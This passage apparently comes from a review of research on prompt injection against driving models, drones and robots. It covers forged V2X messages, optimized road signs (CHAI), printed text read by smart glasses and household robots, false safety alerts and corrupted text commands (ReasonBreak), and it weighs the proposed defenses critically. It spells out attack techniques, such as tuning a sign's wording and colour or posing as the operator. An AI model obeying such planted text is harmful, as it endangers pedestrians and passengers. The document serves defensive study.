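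The guard's improvement over having no guard is harder to judge, because the paper gives conflicting figures for unprotected models. In one place, it reports that six of them, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5-Turbo, each produced three unsafe outputs in the same 500 trials, or 0.6%. Guarded-V2X would then be barely distinguishable from any one of them, because even if the guard had no effect, all three failures would come from the unprotected model about one time in eight.

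Elsewhere the paper reports an improvement over GPT-4.5-Turbo of 34.1 percentage points, or 98.6%. These figures imply an attack success rate of about 35% without protection and 0.5% with it, which is two or three unsafe outputs in 500 rather than zero. The higher starting rate fits the table better, because with the lower one all five other defenses would have made the models less safe.

The results for direct injection are also puzzling. Without protection, every model accepted every attack, and with the safety prompt about 96% succeeded. An early version of Guarded-V2X, with the rule filter, the classifier and the fixed format but without the full set of judges, still let through 55% to 58%. At its threshold of 0.50, the classifier should have missed fewer than 7% of attacks, according to the error rates above. The direct attacks may have been very different from the texts used to measure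 those rates. Dewangan and Msahli attribute the later improvement to calibration and the additional layers, but the zero success rate they report is for two-turn attacks, so comparing the two results does not show how much the judges contributed.

### False alarms and delay

A false-alarm rate of 2.7% is low for a test in which half the messages are attacks. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, the classifier would block about 27 genuine messages for each attack it caught. The blocked messages could include warnings about a closed lane or a stopped vehicle. Road messages may be especially prone to false alarms because genuine advisories often consist of commands, such as to slow down or change lanes.

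The test closest to real traffic used 500 advisories from public logs of a European testbed, to which the researchers added attacks. The classifier flagged 3.1% of harmless messages and missed 4.2% of attacks. The researchers also report an AUROC of 0.89, which is the chance that a random attack gets a higher risk score than a random harmless message. With those error rates, the AUROC should be at least 0.958 × 0.969, or about 0.93, so at least one of the figures appears to be wrong.

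The filter, classifier, format-constrained model and judges finished within 118 milliseconds for 95% of messages, which is within the 150-millisecond budget that Dewangan and Msahli set. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.6 meters in 118 milliseconds. The large models in the final attack tests ran on central computers and took between 4.07 and 4.77 seconds to answer. Guarded-V2X took 4.10 seconds in the same comparison, enough time for the car to travel 57 meters. The short delay therefore applies to the guard at the roadside, not to a system that waits for a large central model.

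Dewangan and Msahli suggest that the format-constrained model and the judges could run centrally too. Round trips in their simulated network averaged 50 milliseconds. If the 118 milliseconds do not already include that trip, the total would be about 168 milliseconds, which is over budget.

The Guarded-V2X researchers say the system is not designed for braking, steering or collision avoidance, which have deadlines of a few milliseconds. They also describe their simulated texts as less varied than real V2X traffic, and plan field tests with a regional transport authority.

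### A false statement in the right format

Suppose the attacker leaves out the command and writes only that the left lane is closed, when it is open. The rule filter finds no attack wording, and the classifier is unlikely to give the text a high score because genuine notices use the same words. The model fills in a lane-closure warning, which is a permitted action, and the judges approve it. The roadside unit then advises drivers to leave an open lane, even though every layer worked as intended.

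Jacob and colleagues likewise say that their own method does not prevent deception. To catch the false closure, the system would need evidence about the road, such as a camera image or reports from other senders. The signed document collection could help if it included the road authority's current list of closures and the software checked each notice against it. But an emergency closure might not be on the list yet, so a system that rejected every unlisted closure could reject a real warning.

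## Road signs written to command a driving model: the CHAI experiments

A printed sign can also carry an indirect prompt injection to a driving model, and it has no signature to check. In *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on a driving system, two drone tasks and a small robotic car. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine.

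### Earlier attacks with visible text

The problem of misleading text in images predates driving models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) traces it to Goh and colleagues, who stuck handwritten labels on objects in 2021. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then classified each object as whatever was written on its label. In a later benchmark of 99 models, such text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

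Two methods from 2024 put a wrong answer in the center of a picture or in a blank margin, where a person would notice it immediately. In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) tried to make the text look as if it belonged in the scene. Their system uses a language model to pick a plausible wrong answer to a given question and a surface where writing might naturally appear, such as a wall or a T-shirt. An image generator then adds the words. The researchers also printed the text for four real scenes, and new photographs of those scenes misled models.

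On questions about driving scenes, SceneTAP's success rate against ChatGPT-4o was 73.4%, compared with 50.9% for text in the center and 48.3% for text in the margin. But 47.1% of the answers counted as successes even with no text added, so SceneTAP raised the rate by about 26 percentage points.

SceneTAP designs its text for one known image and question. But a car approaching a sign photographs it from many distances and angles, and the attacker can't know in advance which image the model will use.

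### One sign for many views

The attacker in CHAI can influence the vehicle only by putting a sign, poster or screen where its camera will see it, and never touches the vehicle or accesses its software. Beforehand, they can send test images to the same model and read its answers. They also know the vehicle's task and the instructions its operator gave the model, which Burbano and colleagues expect to leak or to appear in product documentation. For a commercial car, knowing the exact instructions is a strong assumption.

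The attack is a search over what the sign says and how it looks:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(p,\; g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i^{t}\big]$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the sign's wording and appearance, and $g$ places the sign in image $I_i$. The model $f$ receives this image with its instructions $p$, and $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of images in which the sign works. In the paper, appearance means color, font, size and placement, but the experiments varied only wording and color, to save queries.

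Scoring a sign across several images makes it less effective on any one of them but more effective on new images. In the drone-landing test, signs made for a single image succeeded in 84% of cases on that image but only 48% on images the search had not used. A sign made for the whole set succeeded in 73% of cases on the images in that set and 71% on new ones.

The paper's main example of how a sign's appearance affects the result is a sign reading "Proceed", shown to a driving system while pedestrians were crossing. According to Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, the system correctly stopped when the sign had black letters on neon green but drove on when it had yellow letters on a darker green.

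The researchers don't know why color matters this much. When they optimized color and wording separately, they found that wording matters more. In the landing test with GPT-4o, signs with optimized colors and poorly chosen words succeeded in 6.3% of cases, while signs with well-chosen words and plain colors succeeded in 25.5%. Optimizing both raised the success rate to 72.75%. In the driving test, words picked at random from the researchers' shortlist succeeded in 58% of cases when the goal was to make the car proceed, so that attack would need much less preparation.

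### The driving and drone tests

DriveLM, the driving system, takes images from six cameras. It prompts a multimodal language model with a series of questions about the scene and then requests an action, such as braking or turning left. Burbano and colleagues selected photographs of real streets from the public nuScenes dataset in which a wrong action could cause a collision, and added the signs digitally. They defined the normal action as the model's most frequent answer in eleven runs without a sign. An attack succeeded if the model chose the attacker's action instead.

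The drone tests used simulated images. In the tracking test, a system called CloudTrack searched for a police car, and the attacker put police lettering on a civilian car. In the landing test, the model had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded one.

The results for GPT-4o were:

| Test | No sign (%) | SceneTAP (%) | CHAI (%) | CHAI on new images (%) |
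|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6.22 | 55.67 | 81.78 | 81.92 |
| Drone tracking | 0.00 | 77.00 | 92.00 | 91.00 |
| Drone landing | 0.00 | 6.25 | 72.75 | 71.38 |

The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for drone tracking, which matches neither the 92.0% in its results nor the 92.5% for the second model. The 95.5% figure may come from an earlier version. It also appears in UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the study, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, next to an apparently outdated 68.1% for drone landing. Burbano and colleagues don't give the number of trials for any test, only a total of over one hundred images.

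The second model, InternVL2.5 8B, is smaller and has downloadable weights. On new driving images, it chose the attacker's action in 51% of cases with a sign and 33% without one. Each figure has a reported margin of about 15 points, so this is weak evidence that the sign affected InternVL's driving. The effect was clearer in drone tracking, where the rate rose from 15% to 66.5%.

Both models were far from fit to drive even without the attacker's sign. GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in about one in 16 cases, and InternVL in about one in three. Both are general-purpose models with no special training for driving.

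CHAI beat SceneTAP in every test, but the comparison favors CHAI. SceneTAP gets one attempt per image and has to make its text look natural, while CHAI can try many signs, learn from the model's answers and use conspicuous colors. The paper's claim that CHAI is up to ten times as effective comes from the landing test alone. In the driving test, CHAI was about 1.5 times as effective as SceneTAP.

Only the driving signs were clearly commands. The drone signs made false statements, one about whether a car belonged to the police and the other about which roof was safe. False police lettering might well fool a human observer too. The 92% result for drone tracking therefore shows that the model accepts false labels, and the driving test is better evidence that it follows commands from strangers.

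The model's explanations suggest why it accepted the attackers' signs. In one driving scene, GPT-4o still identified the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals after the researchers added a sign with an instruction to turn left. But it changed its decision to a left turn through the crossing, and gave the traffic signals as its reason. In another scene, GPT-4o followed the attacker's sign even though a genuine stop sign was also in view.

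### The small robotic car

Burbano and colleagues then printed their signs and placed them in front of a small robotic car in a university hallway. A second robotic vehicle blocked the way, so the correct answer was to stop. The sign was either on that vehicle or beside the route.

| Model | No sign (%) | Sign on the vehicle ahead (%) | Sign beside the route (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.28 | 87.76 | 92.50 |
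| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.40 | 54.29 | 42.14 |

GPT-4o's output identified the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The signs worked in good and poor light, and despite distortion from the car's camera.

These percentages measure the model's answers to photographs taken with the car's camera, not collisions. UC Santa Cruz reports that the attacks overrode the small car's navigation, but nobody has published how often the car hit something.

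The paper reports that attacks transfer to new images, but the researchers designed separate signs for the two models, so the results don't show whether a sign made for GPT-4o would also work on InternVL. GPT-4o also turned left in response to signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, but these are single examples without success rates.

### Printed commands outside driving

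In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (January 2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer more thoroughly. Their attacker knows only public information, such as the system's name, and cannot see the user's question or try out signs on the deployed system. The researchers used one open Llama model to choose wording that a model could read reliably, then tested that wording on ten models from four companies.

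In two simulators, one of an indoor space and one of a city, the models answered questions about the scene, planned tasks and gave directions. The printed text succeeded in more than 70% of cases for most combinations of model and task, but in only 16% to 35% of cases for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a small ground vehicle that navigated offices and an outdoor road, success ranged from 80% to 98% across six models. The effect therefore isn't specific to driving, and the attacker doesn't need to tune the text on the target model.

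Most of the models tested followed far fewer commands when the signs were in Chinese, French or Spanish instead of English. GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell from 98% to between 19% and 24%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 95% to between 87% and 88%. An attacker who used a foreign language to avoid attention would therefore lose most of the effect on some models but little on others.

Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's target word appeared in the answer. An answer that used the word while rejecting the command would also count, so the reported success rates are probably somewhat too high.

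*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on smart glasses that describe the surroundings to their wearer, and used a stricter definition of a successful attack. The researchers put printed text in real indoor scenes and tested 12 models on photographs taken through the glasses, mostly from within two meters. For directions, an attack counted only if the model gave the wrong direction and did not attribute its answer to the printed text.

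The results varied a lot with the question. Near stairs, the text made Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly describe the way ahead as safe in 88% of cases and GPT-4o in 62%, but it never worked on the newer Gemini 3 Flash. When asked which way the exit was, Gemini 3 Flash gave the attacker's answer in 54% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 23%, and GPT-4o in none. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/26, so each is probably based on only 26 photographs.

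A newer model is therefore not reliably safer. *INFUSE* (2026) similarly found in October that, across 19 models working as software agents, greater capability alone did not make a model resistant to commands hidden in its input.

Distance and viewing angle both limit these attacks. On Ling and colleagues' vehicle, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 93% at one meter to 82% at three meters and 36% at five. The text worked in only 12% of cases when seen from 60 degrees to the side. In the glasses study, which tested angles only up to 45 degrees, distance had the strongest effect. The most vulnerable model followed the text in 67% of cases at one meter and 29% at two and a half meters.

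A car at 50 km/h covers five meters in 0.36 seconds, so a small sign would become readable too late. To look the same size at 30 meters as at three, a sign has to be ten times as wide and as tall. A billboard or large screen would be big enough but harder to put up unnoticed. A car waiting at a crossing is a much easier target because the attacker can stand close to it. Burbano and colleagues describe this situation for their driving test.

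### Would the rest of the car intervene?

The DriveLM test scored the model's answers to questions about still photographs, and no vehicle moved. In a real car, other software has to turn each answer into a path, and the model receives new images as the car moves. The test can't show whether the model would correct a wrong answer a moment later or whether a single wrong answer would be enough to send a waiting car into a crossing.

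Burbano and colleagues measured a vehicle's path only in a simulated drone landing. The drone always chose a clear roof over one with debris when there was no sign. When a sign declared the roof with debris safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though its height and viewing angle kept changing. This is good evidence that the sign's effect can last through a whole maneuver, at least when nothing else checks the model's choice.

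Critics in the press objected that real cars have other checks. Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, told Ismail that such an attack would matter only if a car relied on a single vision-language-action model for everything from sensing to control. In Mobileye's own system, one component proposes a path, a second judges whether that path is safe and a third supplies an alternative. In the company's example, if the camera and the radar disagree about whether to brake, the lidar (a laser scanner) determines the outcome. Mobileye has an interest in making this argument because it sells the technology, but the argument is sound for obstacles. A pedestrian in front of the car reflects radar and laser light whatever is written on a sign. If the software that brakes for obstacles is independent of the language model and can overrule it, a "Proceed" sign at an occupied crossing should fail.

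Some other commands would leave that software nothing to detect. Suppose a sign tells the car to drive through a red light when the junction is empty. Lidar and radar can't read the sign or see the color of the light, so they can't expose the error. A separate camera network that recognizes traffic lights could catch it, provided the language model can't override that network. If the sign sends the car the wrong way into a one-way street, a map would show the mistake unless roadworks had changed the street's direction that morning. Mobileye also compares a new sign with how other vehicles respond to it, which helps only after some of them have passed.

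Emergency braking also doesn't help against a sign that makes a car stop for no reason, because it can't make the car continue. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies a related attack, in which text in the scene makes the model reason for longer, which slows the robot down.

A second sensor protects the car only if its data reach the brakes without passing through the language model. If one model reads every input and makes the final decision, the extra sensor is not an independent check. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists an attack called RIPA, which uses false lidar information as well as visible text and speech against robots controlled by language models.

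Ismail writes that CHAI can overcome a car's redundant safety measures. The experiments support neither this claim nor Mobileye's confidence, because the systems tested had no such measures. To find out, someone would have to repeat the driving test in closed loop with lidar, a map and rule-based braking switched on, and count how often the car still followed the sign.

An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that vision-language models do not yet control any production car on their own. Li Auto has had a vision-language-action model in customers' cars since 2025, but that doesn't mean the model can override the other safety systems. For now, CHAI is strong evidence that an unprotected model will follow commands written on a sign, but much weaker evidence that the cars people can buy would do the same.

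### Suggested and tested defenses

Burbano and colleagues proposed three defenses but did not test them. The first is a filter that looks for suspicious text in the image or for signs of a hijacked decision in the model's output. The second is training the model to resist such text. The third would adapt methods that can guarantee a correct answer when an attacker controls only a limited patch of the image.

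The CHAI researchers consider two simpler defenses inadequate for public roads. A car could obey only authenticated instructions, but there is no fixed list of people entitled to give instructions on a street. It could also ignore all text, but then it could not read a handheld sign from a worker directing traffic. They think the vehicle has to assess whether an instruction suits its physical state, surroundings and task. UC Santa Cruz says the group still plans to explore authentication, as well as ways to check instructions against the robot's mission and safety.

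Ling and colleagues tested some of the simpler defenses against their own attack. They instructed the model to ignore either all text in the scene or only irrelevant and harmful text. Separately, they used text-recognition software to mask either all text or only text with certain keywords. Every version reduced the attack's success. Masking all text worked best, but it would also hide every street sign. The selective versions kept useful text but let more attacks through, because the attack doesn't depend on obviously malicious words.

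Li and colleagues' filter for smart glasses, TaCo-Guard, is more selective. Text-recognition software finds the writing in an image, and a small language model rates each piece from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The filter blurs anything rated above 0.7 before the image reaches the main model. This cut false assurances about stairs from 100% to 15% for Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model, but only from 62% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers call the filter a prototype and did not test it against attackers who chose their wording to get a low rating.

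Other results suggest that no single filter will be enough. Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, placed objects carrying text in virtual and real settings, including a suburban street, and found that none of the defenses they tried was reliable. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that vulnerability to text in images differs so much between models that one defense can't suit them all.

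On the road, TaCo-Guard would also have the same problem as Guarded-V2X's classifier, because genuine signs often give commands. A road worker's sign may use the same word as the attacker's, and a filter that rates only the wording must blur both signs or let both through.

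## Telling a real warning from a misleading sign: the trust boundary study

Whether a car should obey a sign can depend on the situation rather than the sign's wording. In a study from April 2026, researchers used three cases to examine when a model should let text in the scene override its instructions. In each case, a passenger has told the car to drive straight on, and a sign ahead reads "turn right". The car should turn if a roadblock lies ahead and the sign marks the detour. It should carry on if the words belong to a notice that has nothing to do with traffic, and it should refuse to turn if the turn leads off a cliff.

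The researchers use the term "trust boundary confusion" for the difficulty of telling a real warning from a misleading sign. The trust boundary separates input that may direct the system, such as the passenger's instruction, from input that only describes the surroundings. The system has to let a genuine detour sign direct it, but not a misleading one, and both reach the model through the same camera.

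A model fails closed when it ignores text it should have acted on, and fails open when it acts on text it should have ignored. When a car fails closed by ignoring all text, it keeps following its original instruction instead of stopping, so it drives past a detour sign and up to a roadblock. If it obeys all text, anyone who can print a sign can choose its route, even one that leads off a cliff.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* identifies the missing element as semantic authority. A robot has to know both what a text means and what the text is allowed to change, because the user's instructions may take priority even over a harmless sentence. Counting only successful attacks measures half of this problem, since a model that could not read at all would get a perfect score.

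### Helpful and misleading text in the same test

The trust boundary team therefore paired misleading text with helpful text. Their main dataset covers image editing and household tasks, not driving. In the image editing part, a user requests a change, such as a new hair color, to a photograph with text added to it. The misleading texts are demands for a different or indecent edit, while the helpful texts are copyright notices or requests not to edit the picture. Five user requests, ten added texts and 50 photographs give 2,500 combinations, of which 500 contain helpful text.

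In the household part, a robot has to put away an object such as a credit card. Misleading text directs it to drop the card or throw it out, and the helpful text is a notice about wet paint. This part has 400 combinations, 100 of them helpful. (The dataset's own table lists no wet-paint notices, although the total requires them.)

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Claude model and three models with downloadable weights from the Qwen, InternVL and DeepSeek families. They first checked that the models could read the white text added to the bottom right corner of the image. Most detected it more than 80% of the time and transcribed it closely. The main measure was how often the model's plan of action moved toward the goal in the added text, which was desirable only when the text was helpful rather than misleading.

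### Reading without acting

Most of the models read the text well but rarely acted on it. GPT-5, Qwen, InternVL and DeepSeek each acted on 5% or less of the text, whether helpful or misleading. GPT-4o came closest to the right behavior, following 65% of the helpful text and 8% of the misleading text.

According to the researchers, models with better spatial perception responded more to text in the scene, and most models followed misleading text more readily than helpful text, especially in household tasks. The published averages for each model support only part of this. Gemini did respond to text more than GPT-5, but it followed 45.3% of helpful text and only 5.5% of misleading text. Only Claude followed misleading text more often than helpful text, by 11.5% to 9.3%. These averages appear to come from image editing. The household results may differ, but each model's rate for helpful text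 there is based on at most 100 combinations.

The low rates for misleading text also depend on how the attacker writes it. The researchers put different openings before the same command, such as a claim that the original task was already finished. The most effective combination raised GPT-4o's rate in image editing from 7.8% to 28.7%, and to 50.7% when the text tried to replace the user's task. A warning word at the start made GPT-4o follow both kinds of text more often. Adding even more warnings and symbols lowered the rate for misleading text to 4.7%, perhaps because the command was harder to notice in the longer text.

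These numbers are far below GPT-4o's 82% in CHAI's driving test, but CHAI optimized its signs, while this team mostly used plain text. Text is probably also less effective when it contradicts the user's request, as an order to throw away the credit card does. In the smart-glasses tests, Li and colleagues matched the text to questions a wearer was likely to ask, and a false answer doesn't contradict the request.

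A model that ignores text can appear to have good judgment. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table where a robot arm sorts fruit and vegetables, with a printed note on it, and asked three models for a plan. Across 20 misleading notes, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the note 29.4% of the time, GPT-4o 27.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B only 5.0%. They attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention, because its written reasoning usually didn't mention the note when the attack failed.

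They also write that Qwen complied whenever it mentioned the note, but their counts contradict this. Qwen followed the note in 90 of 1,800 trials, and it mentioned and rejected the note in about 345 others. It complied in roughly a fifth of the trials where it mentioned the note, compared with about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Inattention probably explains part of Qwen's low compliance rate, but Qwen also seems to have judged the notes better when it noticed them.

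### Separating perception from decision

The defense in the trust boundary study makes three calls to the same model. The first lists all text and symbols in the image without deciding what to do about them. The second receives this list, the user's instruction and some safety rules for the setting, and labels the text helpful or misleading. The third writes the plan. If the label is "misleading", the model must ignore the text and follow the user. If it is "helpful", the system hides the user's instruction and the model acts on the text alone.

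The team also tested the first two steps separately. Each cell shows the percentage of misleading text followed, then the percentage of helpful text followed.

| Model | No defense | Listing only | Judging only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 / 65.0 | 2.4 / 70.7 | 1.8 / 97.0 | 0.7 / 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 / 3.7 | 3.5 / 21.3 | 2.9 / 66.0 | 0.0 / 97.0 |
| Gemini | 5.5 / 45.3 | 36.0 / 52.0 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 100.0 |
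| Claude | 11.5 / 9.3 | 29.1 / 28.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 98.0 |
| Qwen | 1.5 / 2.0 | 5.8 / 1.7 | 3.1 / 70.7 | 0.7 / 90.0 |
| InternVL | 3.0 / 5.0 | 6.0 / 0.1 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 2.3 / 91.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 38.0 |

The researchers report that the full defense keeps over 95% of helpful cues in most settings and follows fewer than 3% of misleading ones. Four of the seven models kept more than 95% of helpful cues, but DeepSeek kept only 38%, which lowers the average to about 88%.

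When Gemini and Claude listed the text without judging it, they followed much more of the misleading text. This is good evidence that making a model read more carefully can make it easier to hijack. When they judged the text without listing it, both models rejected nearly everything, including useful notices.

The dataset may partly explain the near-perfect scores. All its helpful texts are warnings or prohibitions, and all its misleading texts push the model toward some other action. A judge could get most of them right by accepting restrictions and rejecting commands, without working out which texts were legitimate. The dataset has no helpful commands like the detour sign and no false prohibitions.

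Having to choose between the user and the sign would also cause trouble on the road. At a roadblock, the car needs both the detour sign and the passenger's destination, but the defense hides the passenger's instruction once it accepts the sign.

### Five earlier defenses compared

The team compared its method with five existing defenses. Three of them deal with readable text. Text-recognition software can extract the words for a safety check, or the multimodal model can transcribe them itself. A filter can instead have a model remove any embedded instruction or warning it finds. These are the results for image editing with GPT-4o, in percent:

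| Defense | Plain text: misleading followed | Plain text: helpful followed | Most effective wording: misleading followed | Most effective wording: helpful followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 55.9 | 28.7 | 53.3 |
| Text-recognition software | 2.0 | 34.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 |
| Transcription by the model | 2.4 | 70.7 | 6.0 | 74.3 |
| Filter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Listing and judging | 1.1 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 86.0 |

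The filter failed closed, blocking every misleading text and every helpful one. Similarly, when Samarakoon and colleagues masked all text in the image, no attack succeeded in 5,400 trials. The robot could still sort the fruit, but only because the task didn't require reading.

The other two earlier defenses, JPEG compression and reducing the number of color levels, target image noise instead of readable text. To test them, the researchers used full access to Qwen to calculate faint pixel changes that pushed it toward a chosen plan. Without a defense, Qwen followed the misleading goal in 94.2% of cases. JPEG compression cut this to 3.6% and reducing color levels cut it to 2.9%, while the filter cut it only to 43.8%.

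The new defense did worse than any of them against this noise. Qwen still followed the misleading goal in 56.2% of cases, because the judging step uses the same model and the noise affects it there too. The researchers see it as a drawback that compression also removes noise designed to push the model toward helpful goals. That loss hardly matters in practice, because real road warnings don't come as invisible noise. Combining compression with the judging step seems the obvious choice.

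### Driving as a demonstration

For the driving test, the study gives examples but no success rates. The researchers edited photographs of real streets from six cameras and instructed the model to drive ahead. The unprotected model turned right when a billboard displayed an instruction to do so, and drove on when the scene instead contained a "Road Closed" sign. With the defense, it ignored the billboard and stopped at the sign.

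A drone example reused CHAI's false safety sign, placed on a crowded roof. The unprotected Qwen model chose that roof, while the defended one compared the sign with the people visible there and chose another. The comparison worked because the image contained evidence that the sign was false.

Three calls in a row also take time, so the researchers suggest training smaller models to do the listing and judging.

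### What the guarantee covers

The team claims certified robustness for its defense, based on a method called randomized smoothing. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, explain how this works for multimodal models. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer comes up with a probability of at least $p$, no change to the image smaller than a radius $R$ can alter it:

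$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The system estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

The radius is usually tiny compared with the change a sign makes to an image. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, it is about 0.32, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of all squared differences. Turning one black pixel white changes three color values by 1, which gives $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. That single-pixel change is outside the guarantee, and a readable sign changes thousands of pixels. The faint noise in the team's own attack could reach a size of about 24 on a 224 by 224 pixel image, also far outside the radius in this example.

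A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the model follows a misleading sign, a certificate for that image would guarantee that it still follows the sign when someone adds a little noise.

Computation is another obstacle, because the usual method needs at least 10,000 noisy copies per image, which would take almost three hours on a single machine at one second each. Seferis and colleagues show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough, with little loss. Their guarantee covers changes to the image while the text instruction stays fixed. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes such certificates as best suited to single perception components, and certifying how a whole model follows instructions as an unsolved challenge.

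For readable text, the trust boundary team argues instead that the attack is harder because an attacker has to deceive both the listing step and the judging step. This puts no upper limit on how often attacks succeed. The listing step is also supposed to copy the attacker's words accurately, so in practice the attacker only has to persuade the judge. The researchers acknowledge that a false claim of a finished task remains a threat because the copied text acts as a second injection. With that wording, the share of helpful text that GPT-4o followed fell to 80.7%.

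The judge has little evidence to use when a text's only sign of authority is its own wording. In the sorting test by Samarakoon and colleagues, no model ever followed an ordinary label, but GPT-4o and Gemini followed notes written as if they came from the system, an operator or a safety procedure in 57% to 80% of trials.

### False warnings that sound true

The main dataset contains no false warnings, but *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested such warnings on a simulated household robot. The robot's model received a picture of the room, its task and a transcript of nearby speech, and the attacker added short safety alerts to the transcript. With the five most effective alerts and no defense, the four models tested stopped in 68% of trials on average.

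Telling the models to treat all speech as unreliable reduced this to 12%, but it also reduced their response to genuine hazards to below 7% in every model. None of the seven sets of instructions that Steinberg and Gal tried enabled the models to reliably tell false alerts from true ones, because both were worded the same way. The researchers recommend checking who is speaking before the text reaches the model, or leaving the decision to a separate safety system.

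The models were more skeptical of some claims that the picture could contradict. A report of an overheating motor stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials, while a report of a spill on the floor stopped it in 2.4%. Steinberg and Gal conclude that alerts work best when a camera cannot check them. The evidence for this is weak, since a report of a gas leak, which a camera also cannot check, stopped the robot in only 3.8% of trials.

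### A message that the road is closed

None of these experiments used radio messages between vehicles, so applying their results to V2X is an inference. Suppose car B receives a signed message from another car saying that the road ahead is closed and B should turn right. The closure may be real, it may concern a different road or have ended an hour ago, or the sender may have invented it. A plain sentence can leave the place, time and authority unclear, and the signature here doesn't establish any of them.

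If B ignores such messages (fails closed), it may reach the roadworks at full speed, but if it obeys them, any car with a valid certificate can divert it. The trust boundary defense would probably accept the message in all three cases, because a closure looks like a legitimate safety restriction and B's camera can't see around the next bend.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* recommends checking who issued a claim from another robot, whether the issuer has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. An ordinary car can report a barrier it has seen, but it has no authority to close a road. The road authority's list of closures could serve as evidence for B, as it could for a roadside unit.

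B can also limit what the message can change. The reported closure could lead B to slow down and plan another route on its own map, while "turn right" has no direct effect on the steering. B would then have time to prepare for a real closure, and would take an unnecessary detour if the report were false. It would reject an instruction to turn off a cliff because its map and sensors show no road there.

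An attacker could still waste people's time, and false closures sent to many cars could jam the streets they divert to. Requiring a second report would help only if the two senders were independent. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, InternVL's model stopped in 66% of trials when it received two different alerts, compared with 36% when it received the same alert twice. An attacker with two forged identities might therefore do better to report a crash from one and smoke from the other than to send the same closure from both.

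## Corrupted text commands to a driving model that reasons: ReasonBreak

Text can disturb a driving model even when it contains no false facts or harmful commands. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues reported in *ReasonBreak* (May 2026) that scrambled spelling and random capitals were enough to change what two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models wrote and where they steered. Two of the researchers, Petit and Monteuuis, had assessed SAE's maneuver messages in 2022.

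### How Alpamayo produces a path

Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models. NVIDIA introduced the first version in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) and later renamed it Alpamayo 1. The model takes camera images, the car's recent motion and a text input, writes a short explanation of what it is about to do, and outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. A separate component, the path decoder, computes the path from the image data and the model's internal record of its explanation, so the images can affect the path without passing through the written explanation.

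Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*, it has a new underlying language model, accepts navigation instructions as text, and was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training favors those that score well.

NVIDIA (2026) describes the Alpamayo models as teachers from which developers can derive smaller models, and does not intend them to run directly in cars. ReasonBreak did not cover a newer version, Alpamayo 2 Super, which is available for commercial use. The results below come from recorded drives and simulation, and may not apply to the smaller models that a car would run.

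### Same meaning, damaged spelling

The attacker in ReasonBreak can send text to the model and read its answers, but has no access to its internals. They can change capitalization, scramble words or alter single characters, as long as the text keeps its intended meaning. They cannot add instructions. The camera images and all other inputs stay the same.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues motivate this attack by pointing to errors made by speech recognition and other software that prepares text for the model. The attack only loosely resembles those errors, because speech recognition more often replaces one real word with another than puts random capitals inside a word. The main text input in the tests was 29 tokens long, the same length as the model's default prompt, and the results label it as system and user text. A passenger does not speak the system text, so an attacker would need another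 way to reach it.

Alpamayo 1.5's navigation instructions are a more plausible entry point, because they change from trip to trip and could come from outside the car. Corrupting them changed the reasoning in 36% of cases, compared with 42% for the main input, and changed the path in 12% of cases, the same as for the main input.

A language model measures changes in the driving model's reasoning. It splits each explanation into the object that matters, its relation to the car, the risk it implies and the planned action, then scores how much each part differs from the explanation the driving model gave for clean text.

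### Many tries or one

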